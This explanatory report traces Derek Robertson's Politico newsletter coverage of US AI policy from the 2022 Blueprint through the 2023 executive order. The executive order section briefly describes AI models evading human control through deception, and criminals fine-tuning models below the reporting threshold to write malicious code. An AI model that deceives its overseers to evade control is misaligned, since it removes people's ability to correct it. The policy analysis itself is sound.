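# Derek Robertson's newsletter coverage of US federal AI policy, 2022–2024

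## The newsletter and the first federal AI principles, 2022 to early 2023

Derek Robertson covered technology and politics for Digital Future Daily, a newsletter of the Washington news outlet Politico. His time there overlapped with the US federal government's first sustained attempt to set terms for artificial intelligence. In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a list of nonbinding principles. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with no regulatory powers, published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Later that year, Congress held hearings and the president issued an executive order. In 2024 groups in the Senate and the House each proposed plans for legislation.

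When this coverage began, Congress had passed no general law regulating AI. Federal policy consisted largely of guidance, plans, and older statutes that agencies applied to new software. A reporter on the beat therefore had to keep judging which announcements would change what companies did.

### Robertson and Digital Future Daily

Robertson wrote about where "emerging technology, politics, and Silicon Valley culture" meet, according to *Derek Robertson*, his speaker page for the March 2024 SXSW festival in Texas. Participants supply these descriptions themselves, so this is roughly how he presented his own job. He also contributed to Politico Magazine and had written for The Atlantic, The New Republic and The Ringer. Earlier he was digital editor of the city magazine Indianapolis Monthly, and he taught at Indiana University-Purdue University Indianapolis.

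*Derek Robertson*, an index kept by the Benton Institute, a nonprofit that follows communications policy, shows the range of his work. Around the 2022 midterm elections, he was writing about two Senate candidates from venture capital. Other entries cover crime in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) and Republican senators who wanted to subsidize advanced manufacturing. Later ones cover Elon Musk's fight with a Brazilian judge and the California governor's plan to remove smartphones from classrooms. Most of these pieces are about politicians, founders and voters, and hardly any are about the text of a regulation. His judgments about AI policy are mostly political judgments about who wants what, who has the power to get it, and whether the parties will split over it.

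He shared the newsletter with a small team that included the reporters Ben Schreckinger and Mohar Chatterjee. A typical issue opened with its longest piece, followed by shorter items on other news, with sponsors' messages in between. Some issues carried a guest essay, and a recurring feature put five set questions to someone working in technology or policy, such as Steven Renderos, executive director of the advocacy group MediaJustice. MediaJustice's *Steven Renderos Featured in Politico's Digital Future Daily* lists some of the questions, including what the government could be doing about technology, what had surprised Renderos most that year, and which book had shaped his idea of the future.

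Because of this layout, the byline at the top of an issue does not reliably show whose opinion a sentence expresses. An issue under Robertson's name could include a shorter item signed by a colleague, or an essay by someone who did not work for Politico. Opinions in the interviews are easier to attribute. When Jenna Leventoff, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told the newsletter that AI was both overhyped and a little under-hyped, the opinion was hers, whoever wrote the questions.

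Robertson's own analysis needs more careful attribution, because he built much of it from other people's arguments. For example, he wrote about Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who had written a book about regulating large technology companies. Wheeler wanted new agencies with wide powers to decide what served the public interest. According to the Benton Institute's summary, Robertson called this "something like 'regulatory futurism'", a label that does not commit him to the proposal. Similarly, when he wrote about polls, only the interpretation of the results was his.

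The best evidence of Robertson's views is what he wrote in his own voice, without attributing it to a source. He wrote that frontier technologies had been pleasant to cover because they were "decidedly less partisan than most policy issues", and that this might be changing. Writing about Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he argued that individual personalities and fortunes matter far more in Silicon Valley startups than in older, consensus-minded corporations. His choice of whom to quote is weaker evidence, because a reporter who quotes only skeptics shows something about what he finds important in a story, but doesn't necessarily agree with them.

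Benton's entries for Robertson include nothing on either of the two documents that opened the period. Politico did cover the first, the Blueprint. *October 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Kennedy and Lau, 2022) mentions a Politico interview with Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who saw the Blueprint as "a stake in the ground" and compared it to Thor striking the earth with his hammer. The roundup doesn't name the reporter, so it doesn't show whether Robertson was involved.

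### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, released the Blueprint on October 4, 2022. Alondra Nelson, the office's deputy director for science and society, had called in Wired a year earlier for a bill of rights for a world powered by AI. In the post announcing the Blueprint, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer described a year of panels, public listening sessions and written submissions. Hundreds of people took part, including high school students, software engineers, company heads and civil servants.

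The harms they had in mind were those of software that ranks, screens and flags people. Their examples were older Americans who lost health benefits after a change to an algorithm, a student whom video surveillance software wrongly flagged for cheating, fathers whom police arrested because of facial recognition errors, and Black patients who could not get a kidney transplant after an AI system had rated their disease as less risky. Against these, OSTP set five principles:

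- **Safe and effective systems.** People should have protection from systems that are unsafe or do not work.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Systems should not discriminate, and designers should build and use them equitably.
- **Data privacy.** Safeguards against abusive data practices should come built in, and people should have a say over how others use data about them.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
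- **Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human being who can quickly consider and remedy a problem.

OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) gives detailed guidance under its first principle. Developers should consult affected communities and experts about possible risks, test a system before deployment, reduce the risks they find, and keep monitoring the system once it is in use. The testing should show that the system is safe and effective for its intended purpose, and developers should also guard against unsafe outcomes outside that purpose. For a tool that helps decide who gets a kidney, that would mean talking to patients and kidney specialists early, checking the scores across groups of patients before any hospital relied on them, and checking again afterwards. These steps were voluntary, so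 a hospital or vendor that skipped them all would not have broken any rule in the Blueprint, though it might have broken some other law.

OSTP deliberately wrote "automated systems" where many readers expected "AI". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the document, explained in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that the effects at issue went beyond whatever counted as AI in October 2022, and that what counted as AI "could change by November, 2022". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. The broad term kept the principles from going out of date with a particular technique, but the cases behind them involved benefits decisions and arrests, and chatbots were about to dominate public debate.

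Nelson and colleagues intended the Blueprint for several kinds of readers. Product managers could use it as a checklist, parents as a list of questions for school administrators, and workers as support in arguing for better conditions. Policymakers could turn its measures into law. A technical companion gave examples and concrete steps. None of it was binding. The reporter Garance Burke noted that the Blueprint set out no specific enforcement actions and that officials meant it as a call to action for the government.

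The firmer part of the announcement was the list of agency actions in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability*. Some rested on existing law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders must give a specific and accurate reason when they refuse credit, even if the refusal came from a complex model that is hard to interpret. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department had issued guidance on hiring algorithms and disability law in May 2022, five months before the Blueprint. Other actions were rules still in preparation. The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed to prohibit discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions, and the Federal Trade Commission was exploring rules on commercial surveillance. The housing department also promised guidance on tenant-screening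 software, and the Education Department promised to release recommendations on AI in teaching by early 2023.

The news site The Record pointed out that some of this work was under way before the announcement. That makes the list less impressive, but it also shows that the agencies' power came from existing law. An agency could act against a lender or a landlord because Congress had written a fair lending or fair housing law decades earlier, and it would have had the same authority without the Blueprint. Under this approach, which policy people call sector-specific regulation, the agencies that already oversee hiring, finance or health care deal with AI in their own fields, without a new AI agency. The White House likewise offered the Blueprint in its fact sheet as a guide for policy wherever existing law left a gap.

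Civil rights groups and many technologists reacted warmly. The White House's *What They Are Saying* (2022) collects praise that the administration selected, so it is not a measure of opinion, but its contributors include serious figures. One was James Hendler of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, who welcomed the United States "joining an international movement" to understand and control new computing technologies. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, urged federal and state agencies to carry out the recommendations and Congress to write them into law.

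Wired called the Blueprint largely toothless, in a passage that Mind Matters (2022) reprinted. The magazine argued that a white paper might influence which systems federal agencies bought, and might help parents or workers ask better questions, but could not constrain the large technology companies that were doing most to shape AI. Venkatasubramanian disputed the idea that the government was the document's only target. That fairly describes what its writers wanted, but it does not answer Wired's point about power over companies. Alex Engler, writing for the legal site Lawfare, had a narrower objection. According to Patlan and colleagues, he thought the Blueprint put AI harms in context much better than the Trump administration's earlier guidance had, but he found gaps, particularly over federal law enforcement's use of AI.

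The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, objected from the other direction. Patlan and colleagues report that it warned that parts of the document might "handcuff" the United States in competition with other countries, and blamed the breadth of its definition of automated systems, which Venkatasubramanian had defended. Since the Blueprint had no legal force, the warning makes sense as one about what might come next. If Congress or an agency had copied the definition into a binding rule, as Consumer Reports hoped, it could have covered a great deal of ordinary business software. The two camps therefore disagreed about whether the Blueprint should become law, rather than about its effect in October 2022, which was small.

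### NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework

The second document had a stronger legal basis because Congress had ordered it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the annual defense authorization law, directed NIST to produce a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. Companies did not have to follow the framework, which NIST presented as voluntary guidance for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems.

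The law firm Orrick's *NIST releases new AI framework to help organizations mitigate risk* (2023) sets out the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications would apply them roughly as follows. Governing means deciding who is responsible for the model and building a culture in which staff report problems. Mapping means writing down what the model is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong in that setting. The bank then measures those risks, for instance by comparing error rates between groups of applicants, and manages them by dealing first with the ones likely to do the most damage, which might mean retraining the model or dropping it.

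NIST also listed the qualities that the process should aim at. A trustworthy system, on its definition, is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Much of this overlaps with the Blueprint's principles, but NIST wrote about what an organization should do internally, whereas OSTP wrote about what the public should be able to expect. The framework also isn't specific to any industry or use, so a hospital and a software company can both apply it. A companion Playbook suggests specific actions. NIST released the Playbook for public comment on the same day, along with a roadmap for later work and tables matching the framework to other standards and to US and EU documents.

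Businesses liked this document much better than the Blueprint. According to *NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, more than 240 organizations had given feedback, and the backers included IBM, Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The US Chamber of Commerce also backed the framework, less than four months after attacking the Blueprint. Companies probably preferred the framework because they had helped draft it and because it focused on risk management, which they already practiced, while OSTP had written about rights, which people may one day go to court over. The absence of penalties cannot explain the change, since both documents were voluntary. The launch also drew both parties. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, and Zoe Lofgren,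 its senior Democrat, spoke, as did Nelson.

NIST cannot fine anyone or forbid anything, yet it ended up near the center of federal AI policy, partly because Congress had given it that job and had given nobody the job of regulating AI as such. NIST also had experience in testing technology. It had been evaluating fingerprint identification systems since the 1960s and later ran public trials of face recognition and search technology. Its lack of power was also useful. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's program on trustworthy AI, linked the agency's non-regulatory status to its close partnerships with industry and others in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her 2023 testimony to two House subcommittees. A company will more readily show its problems to an agency that cannot punish it for them, though the company can also stop cooperating at any time.

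Tabassi, speaking for the agency that produced the framework, told the subcommittees that organizations in the United States and abroad were adopting it and that it had been "exceptionally well-received". Adoption is a loose measure, since a company can adopt a framework of this kind by naming it in a policy document, and nobody checks whether the company did the testing or whether the testing changed a decision to release a product.

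Tabassi also acknowledged a scientific difficulty. Evaluators cannot judge whether a system is fit to use from accuracy figures alone, because the acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error could do in a given setting. A model that mislabels one photograph in a hundred may be fine for sorting holiday pictures but unacceptable for identifying suspects. Evaluators therefore need to know the use before they can say what a good score is, which is difficult for general-purpose models that people put to thousands of uses. Tabassi described NIST's efforts as a vital but small portion of the research that testing trustworthy AI would require.

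ChatGPT made that problem urgent within months of the framework's release. In June 2023 NIST set up a public working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. About 1,000 volunteers joined and began work on guidelines for testing models before deployment, tracing where digital content comes from, disclosing incidents and governing systems in use. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST a much larger share of this work, and the US AI Safety Institute, which would test the most advanced models, was set up inside the agency.

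## Congress looks for an approach, May to September 2023

Members of Congress took up AI in the spring of 2023 without much of a plan. In mid-April Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, announced a proposal to "get ahead of" the technology. According to POLITICO's *'It's got everyone's attention'*, hardly anyone else in Congress knew it was coming, not even key committee leaders. Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, encouraged by the software lobby, were debating whether to put AI rules into their data privacy bill.

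On May 16 Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken in an imitation of his voice, which software had cloned from his floor speeches. Altman suggested that the government might license and test AI models above a certain level of capability. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The day before, in *Inside the AI culture war* (2023), an issue of the newsletter that Robertson helped with, Schreckinger had warned that even AI "cannot outrun the culture war", but at the hearing the two parties mostly agreed.

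### "The one big problem Washington faces on AI"

Two days after the hearing, Robertson wrote in *The one big problem Washington faces on AI* (2023) that even Congress' best, bipartisan effort might be a step behind, because lawmakers were dealing with today's problems, "or even yesterday's". He thought they were largely applying a vocabulary from the social media era, with its worries about data privacy and safety, "to an entirely new technology". He pointed out that when Congress first looked at the web in the early 1990s, nobody could have known it would lead to a fight over TikTok, and he asked what lawmakers could be missing now.

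The transcript partly supports his account. Durbin brought up Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked what would happen if companies trained models on the personal data that social media platforms collect and used those models to capture people's attention. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained that Congress had never passed a national privacy standard.

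When Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media", he meant that lawmakers had waited too long and should not do so again. That is a reasonable lesson even if a chatbot has little in common with Facebook. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, also treated the lessons of social media as a sound basis for regulation in his response to the hearing (CNAS, 2023). Other proposals at the hearing did not draw on social media. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global oversight. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, in something like a clinical trial.

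### A new agency, existing regulators, or neither

For the rest of the issue, Robertson relied on four people who disagreed about what to do. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, came closest to Robertson's own argument. Hammond said people were "borrowing mental models from data privacy debates from five years ago", which left them unable to say what they wanted to regulate. They were putting general-purpose systems with "uncanny levels of understanding and reasoning", he said, in the same category as ten-year-old software.

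Hammond's main concern was the most advanced AI. He had recently written in Politico Magazine about guardrails for artificial general intelligence, systems that would surpass human abilities. He noted that even Altman had asked for federal licenses only in extreme cases, such as highly sophisticated autonomous agents or a model that could design a new pathogen. Such a narrow license would exempt ordinary business software and let the government focus its limited expertise on a few developers. Someone would still have to decide which models were dangerous enough to require a license, preferably before their release, and there was no settled way to measure the danger.

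Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, wanted Washington to keep its sector-specific approach. Robertson quoted her from Morning Tech, another Politico newsletter, where she had told his colleague Mallory Culhane that existing regulators were best placed to oversee AI because "they have industry-specific knowledge". Christina Montgomery of IBM had made a similar case at the hearing, asking Congress to write rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, instead of "regulating the technology itself".

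Marcus had given the senators the main reason to doubt this. He said that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could each deal with part of the problem, but that there were so many risks, and so much to keep up with, that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level body working full-time on AI. A general-purpose model also doesn't clearly belong under any of the agencies that Congress set up for banks, employers or hospitals. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the senators who supported an AI agency at the hearing included the Democrats Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham.

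Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, also wanted a new agency. He accepted much of Omaar's case, including that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could already punish discrimination by hiring software and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could police fraud. But he argued that a new body, built on new principles, would have the "agility" to meet unforeseen threats. An article from Brookings, another Washington think tank, likewise argued that an agency should have AI as its central focus, and that Congress should not simply add AI to an older authority.

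Wheeler praised a bill that Michael Bennet of Colorado and Welch had reintroduced that same day, the Digital Platform Commission Act. Bennet had first proposed it in 2022. Altman's testimony gave the idea new momentum, Axios (2023) reported, and the new version dealt with AI more explicitly. According to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024), its main features were:

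- five commissioners, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm, with no more than three from one party
- an 18-member council of platform representatives, public interest advocates and academics, and technical experts, which would propose codes and standards
- power to require audits and public risk assessments from the largest platforms
- yearly penalties of up to 15 percent of a platform's global revenue
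- a budget rising from $100 million to $500 million by fiscal 2027

The council would have taken six months to a year over each proposal, and the commission another 45 to 90 days to accept or reject it. A new standard would have taken at least seven months by this route, though the commission could also have made rules in the ordinary way. ChatGPT was less than six months old when Bennet reintroduced the bill, so despite the "agility" Wheeler hoped for, the process could still have been slow relative to changes in AI.

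The bill is also better evidence for Robertson's argument than the hearing was. It defined a digital platform as an online service that connects consumers with each other or with sellers, and covered AI by including content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes". Many of the commission's powers were those of a social media regulator, such as powers over content moderation policies, data portability and age verification. A company with a dangerous model that it had not yet released would have fit the definition poorly. Robertson mentioned the bill in one sentence, as background to Wheeler, and did not make this point himself.

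Neil Chilson of Stand Together, a philanthropic group, opposed both a new agency and new legislation. He was "puzzled by what problem people are trying to solve", and worried that a mistake would deprive consumers of the benefits of AI and give ground to China. Robertson presented him as one of the "more libertarian-minded thinkers" who would wait until a tangible risk appeared. The argument for waiting is that a rule imposes burdens immediately, but regulators can't tell whether it prevents a harm they haven't yet identified. Existing laws against fraud and discrimination would apply in the meantime. But Marcus had already given the senators an example of harm, in which a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

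### The duty of care

Wheeler wanted to base regulation on the "duty of care", an idea from English common law. In negligence law, people must take reasonable care to avoid injuring others whom their conduct could foreseeably harm. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed this duty and caused the injury by breaching it. A shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor without a warning sign may have to pay a customer who slips, because the fall was foreseeable, but would usually not have to pay for a freak accident.

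In Wheeler's version, a company would be responsible for finding and reducing its product's potential harms, and a regulator could presumably step in before anyone was hurt. This approach is attractive for a fast-moving technology because Congress would only have to write down the duty once, and what counts as reasonable care could then change along with the products.

Robertson objected that the duty depends on "foreseeability", which is "a little bit tricky" when even developers sometimes cannot explain what is happening inside their systems. This is a fair worry, but it covers less than he implied. A drug company can learn from trials that a compound damages some patients' livers without knowing exactly how the compound works. Likewise, an AI company that doesn't understand its model's inner workings can still foresee that a chatbot will sometimes give wrong answers about drug interactions,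 a case Blumenthal had raised. Robertson's point is much stronger for abilities that nobody has yet seen in any model. A company would have to look for the harms those abilities might cause, and the question becomes how much testing is enough. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, but no federal agency had the job of deciding whether that was sufficient.

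Robertson did not choose among the four, and concluded that the disagreement left Washington to do what it could about "the issues that are in front of it". His example was a House subcommittee debate, covered by his colleagues Mohar Chatterjee and Rebecca Kern, about rights in the images, essays and songs that generative AI produces. He ranked AI with the printing press and the internet, but thought that for now the average person was "just here for the memes". He began the piece by faulting lawmakers for working on today's problems and ended by treating this as about all they could do, and the two positions are in some tension.

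### "Why AI is such a hard problem for DC"

More proposals followed over the summer. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Graham wrote a bill to create a digital regulator with a broad remit that included competition. Lenhart (2023) listed the bill among that year's proposals. On September 8 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a comprehensive AI law. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", or models for high-risk situations, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain licenses. People could sue over violations of privacy or civil rights, and the legal shield for platforms would not cover AI. The law firm Mintz's newsletter *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023) reports that Blumenthal hoped to have legislation ready by the end of the year.

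This outline went well beyond the social media vocabulary that Robertson had criticized in May. It included limits on children's use of generative AI and a provision on platform liability, but it also proposed licensing advanced models, which had no counterpart in social media policy. Blumenthal compared the outline's approach to high-risk models with the control of nuclear proliferation.

Schumer held the first of nine planned "AI Insight Forums", closed meetings where senators could question executives, researchers, labor leaders and civil rights groups, on September 13. Robertson's next long look at Congress, *Why AI is such a hard problem for DC* (2023), came two weeks later, after Politico's own AI & Tech Summit. He found the speakers fairly clear about competition with China and much vaguer about what to do at home. Lawmakers "didn't offer much reassurance in the form of proposals",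 he wrote, and said they were still working on basic questions.

The California Republican Jay Obernolte, vice chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, raised the most basic question, which was whether Congress would take "a broad-based approach with a new agency" or "empower our existing sectoral regulators". Wheeler and Omaar had given opposite answers four months earlier. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, added that a fight over a possible government shutdown was now an obstacle to any AI bill.

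Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who co-hosted the forum with Schumer, was more hopeful. He thought it "very likely" that lawmakers would pass "at least some narrow pieces of an AI regulatory regime" before that Congress ended in January 2025. Robertson noted that Young was vague about which pieces, beyond saying that automated weapons deserved more concern than AI entertainment in apps.

Robertson concluded that all this talk showed "how much Silicon Valley is still in the driver's seat", "at least for the moment". He quoted his colleague Daniella Cheslow, who had written that regulators were relying partly on the industry's goodwill. One of her examples was a vice president of the chipmaker Qualcomm, who had said that "quite a few of us have our own set of guardrails". A few remarks at a conference are weak evidence, but events elsewhere also suggested that the industry had influence.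 Confino's *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (2023) reports that the guests at Schumer's first forum included Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and that Hawley called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age". IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the Blumenthal–Hawley outline at a hearing on September 12, partly because it "doesn't attempt to answer every question by design". Even so, a licensing law would have let a federal body refuse Microsoft a license.

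The companies also disagreed about what they wanted. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, told Axios (2023) in December that their disagreement had been "paralyzing" for Congress, and that the effort had not "come to much more than conversation". On her account, the industry had done more to delay a law than to shape one. Robertson's own issue also included an exception to his verdict, the export controls that already restricted China's access to advanced chips. Companies in the United States still largely set their own rules for AI models.

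### Would Congress pass anything?

Many others shared Robertson's doubts. In July, Axios predicted in *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023) that the forums would delay any comprehensive law until 2024 at the earliest. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat working with Schumer, did not expect one by the end of 2023 but thought a package was possible the next year, according to The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely* (2023). Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, told a Senate hearing that it was "annoying" to take up AI when Congress had failed to agree on data privacy. According to Mintz, other senators wanted a privacy law first, which suggests that some of the older vocabulary was still useful.

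Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, went further than Robertson. On the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023) he predicted that Congress would pass no AI-related legislation that session. In the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) he blamed the breadth of the subject, the number of interest groups, and extreme proposals, including a new agency and licensing, that crowded out practical ones. He argued that the United States had never had a "Federal Internet Agency" and already had 434 federal departments whose rules could apply to AI. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had similarly told Politico that if Congress overreached "we may come up with goose eggs".

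Hammond had sharply criticized how lawmakers thought about AI, but he was one of the few people optimistic that they would pass a law. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), he announced a public bet that Congress would enact "major AI regulation" by January 10, 2025. He would win $400 if it did and pay $800 if it didn't, so the bet made sense only if he put the chance above two in three. That was surprisingly confident, since he wrote in the same post that the probability "may not be high in absolute terms". However, the terms favored him, because a law in any one of several areas would count, even if it was a bad one.

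He argued mainly that Congress can move suddenly in a crisis. It had passed a $2.2 trillion relief act about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared Covid a pandemic, and he expected a similar shock to alert lawmakers to advanced AI. He also pointed to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The version the Senate approved in July 2023 mentioned artificial intelligence 131 times, and one provision set up a competition to detect deepfakes. If provisions like these counted, Young's forecast was fairly safe, unlike Thierer's.

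In September, Robertson had doubts about who was making the decisions while Congress deliberated, and he looked mainly at legislators and companies. He never predicted that Congress would pass nothing. Thierer thought the most important policymaking in the short term was in the federal agencies, and warned that if Congress did nothing, the executive branch and the states would go ahead with their own plans. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30.

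## The 2023 executive order and the AI Safety Institute

Executive Order 14110 was mostly a list of assignments for federal agencies. Akin Gump's *Timeline* (2023), a law firm guide, lists directives to more than 20 of them, with deadlines 30 to 365 days after the signing. Kerry, in *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered*, put the order's length at 110 pages, a record for an executive order, and recalled hearing the legal scholar Anu Bradford call it "the mother of all AI legislation". Unlike legislation, the order could only tell agencies how to use powers they already had, and the next president could reverse it.

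These are some of the assignments in the official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023):

| Deadline | Agency | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Commerce | Make developers of the most powerful models report to the government |
| 150 days | Treasury | Publish a report on how financial institutions can manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks |
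| 180 days | Defense and Homeland Security | Complete pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software |
| 180 days | Homeland Security | Work NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure |
| 270 days | NIST | Write guidelines for testing models, and a companion to its framework for generative AI |
| 270 days | Energy | Plan tools to check whether models can produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats |

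Once Homeland Security finished its voluntary infrastructure guidelines, the national security adviser and the White House budget office had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making them mandatory. But Biden could only encourage independent regulatory agencies to act, because the order did not bind them. These agencies include the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had both figured in that spring's debate over whether existing regulators could handle AI.

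### The reporting duty and its threshold

The main duty on private companies rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performed well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, finding software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

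Nobody can apply that definition to a model before testing it. So the order added a simpler test, which would hold until the Commerce Department wrote its own: any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. An operation here is one step of arithmetic, like a multiplication. Developers above the line had to tell the government about:

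- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, which are its learned parameters, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

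Developers usually estimate the computation in a training run as six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Roughly two of the six go to running the model on the text and four to working out how to adjust it. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a sixteenth of the threshold, so the developer would have had nothing to report. The model would have needed about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross the threshold with the same amount of training text.

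The duty did not allow the Commerce Department to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Axios (2023) noted two days after the signing that the order had no licensing requirement and no rule making companies disclose the sources of their training data. The New Atlantis' *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still argued that using a law meant to secure supplies in a crisis to regulate a new technology "surely strains the law's intent". But the order used the act only to demand information, and the objection would have been much stronger against a rule that controlled releases.

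### Robertson on signing day

Robertson led his October 30 issue with the order, but wrote about only one part of it. In *AI vs. the health bureaucracy* (2023), he considered how hard it would be for a "lumbering bureaucracy" to keep up with software that can change itself. He drew on a report by his colleague Daniel Payne, who had found AI products entering hospitals and doctors' offices without the testing that the government usually requires of medical tools. Troy Tazbaz, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had told Payne that AI might need "a vastly different paradigm" of regulation, with continuing audits as products changed. Robertson connected this to the "agile" regulation that Tom Wheeler had proposed.

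The order directed the Department of Health and Human Services to write a strategic plan and set up a task force. Robertson wrote that this "doesn't necessarily set new rules" for safety and privacy in health care but started a plan to create them, adding "(Eventually. Maybe.)". He quoted a health care lawyer who saw no prospect of legislation, and he closed with Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who said that after the order "comes the budget battle, then comes the implementation".

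Agencies met the order's deadlines, by the administration's own account. Axios (2024) reported that officials said in January 2024 they had finished all the 90-day tasks. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) announced that agencies had completed on time all of the more than one hundred tasks due in the first year. An agency could complete many of these tasks by publishing a document. Kerry thought the most consequential product was the White House budget office's March 2024 guidance on how agencies should manage their own AI, with special categories for uses that affect people's rights or safety. The guidance created no new federal rule for a hospital buying diagnostic software, for example, which is close to what Robertson had expected.

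### "A security loophole in Biden's AI executive order"

A month after the signing, on the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the newsletter ran a critique of the order's main idea, *A security loophole in Biden’s AI executive order* (Robertson, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, 2023). In a short introduction, Robertson raised but didn't answer a question he said people in the tech world had about the order: "does it focus on the right things?" The critique itself was a guest essay by two computer scientists, Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT and Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin.

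Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama agreed that the dangers were real, but thought a duty that applied only to the largest models was inadequate. They cited FraudGPT, a service on the dark web that writes malicious code. A criminal could build something similar by fine-tuning an ordinary foundation model, or training it a little further, on malicious code. That model could be well below the reporting threshold. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model above on a billion tokens would add only about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or 1/15,000 of the operations used in its original training. The order's definition did, in effect, cover models that someone "could easily modify" into dangerous ones, but the provisional threshold counted only operations.

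They also argued that the duty was unnecessary because there were more direct defenses. Most cyberattacks exploit bugs, so software with fewer bugs would better resist attacks, whether or not the attackers used AI. They hoped to achieve this through formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified. It had always been too laborious for wide use, but they expected AI to reduce the work. They credited the order's drafters with recognizing that AI could help secure software.

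Even if formal verification becomes cheap, a proof covers only the properties that someone has written down, so it does not protect against a stolen password or an employee who falls for a fake email. Cheaper proofs also would not make reporting unnecessary, because a biological weapon does not depend on a software bug.

Finally, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama objected that the rules would expand. The "modest reporting requirements" might turn into the licensing that Sam Altman had asked for, and as computing became cheaper, the rules would also cover researchers and small companies. The two thought this would hurt safety, because solving hard safety problems requires an open exchange of ideas. They noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about foundation models while building them, and took the subtext to be that only these companies could be trusted with the technology.

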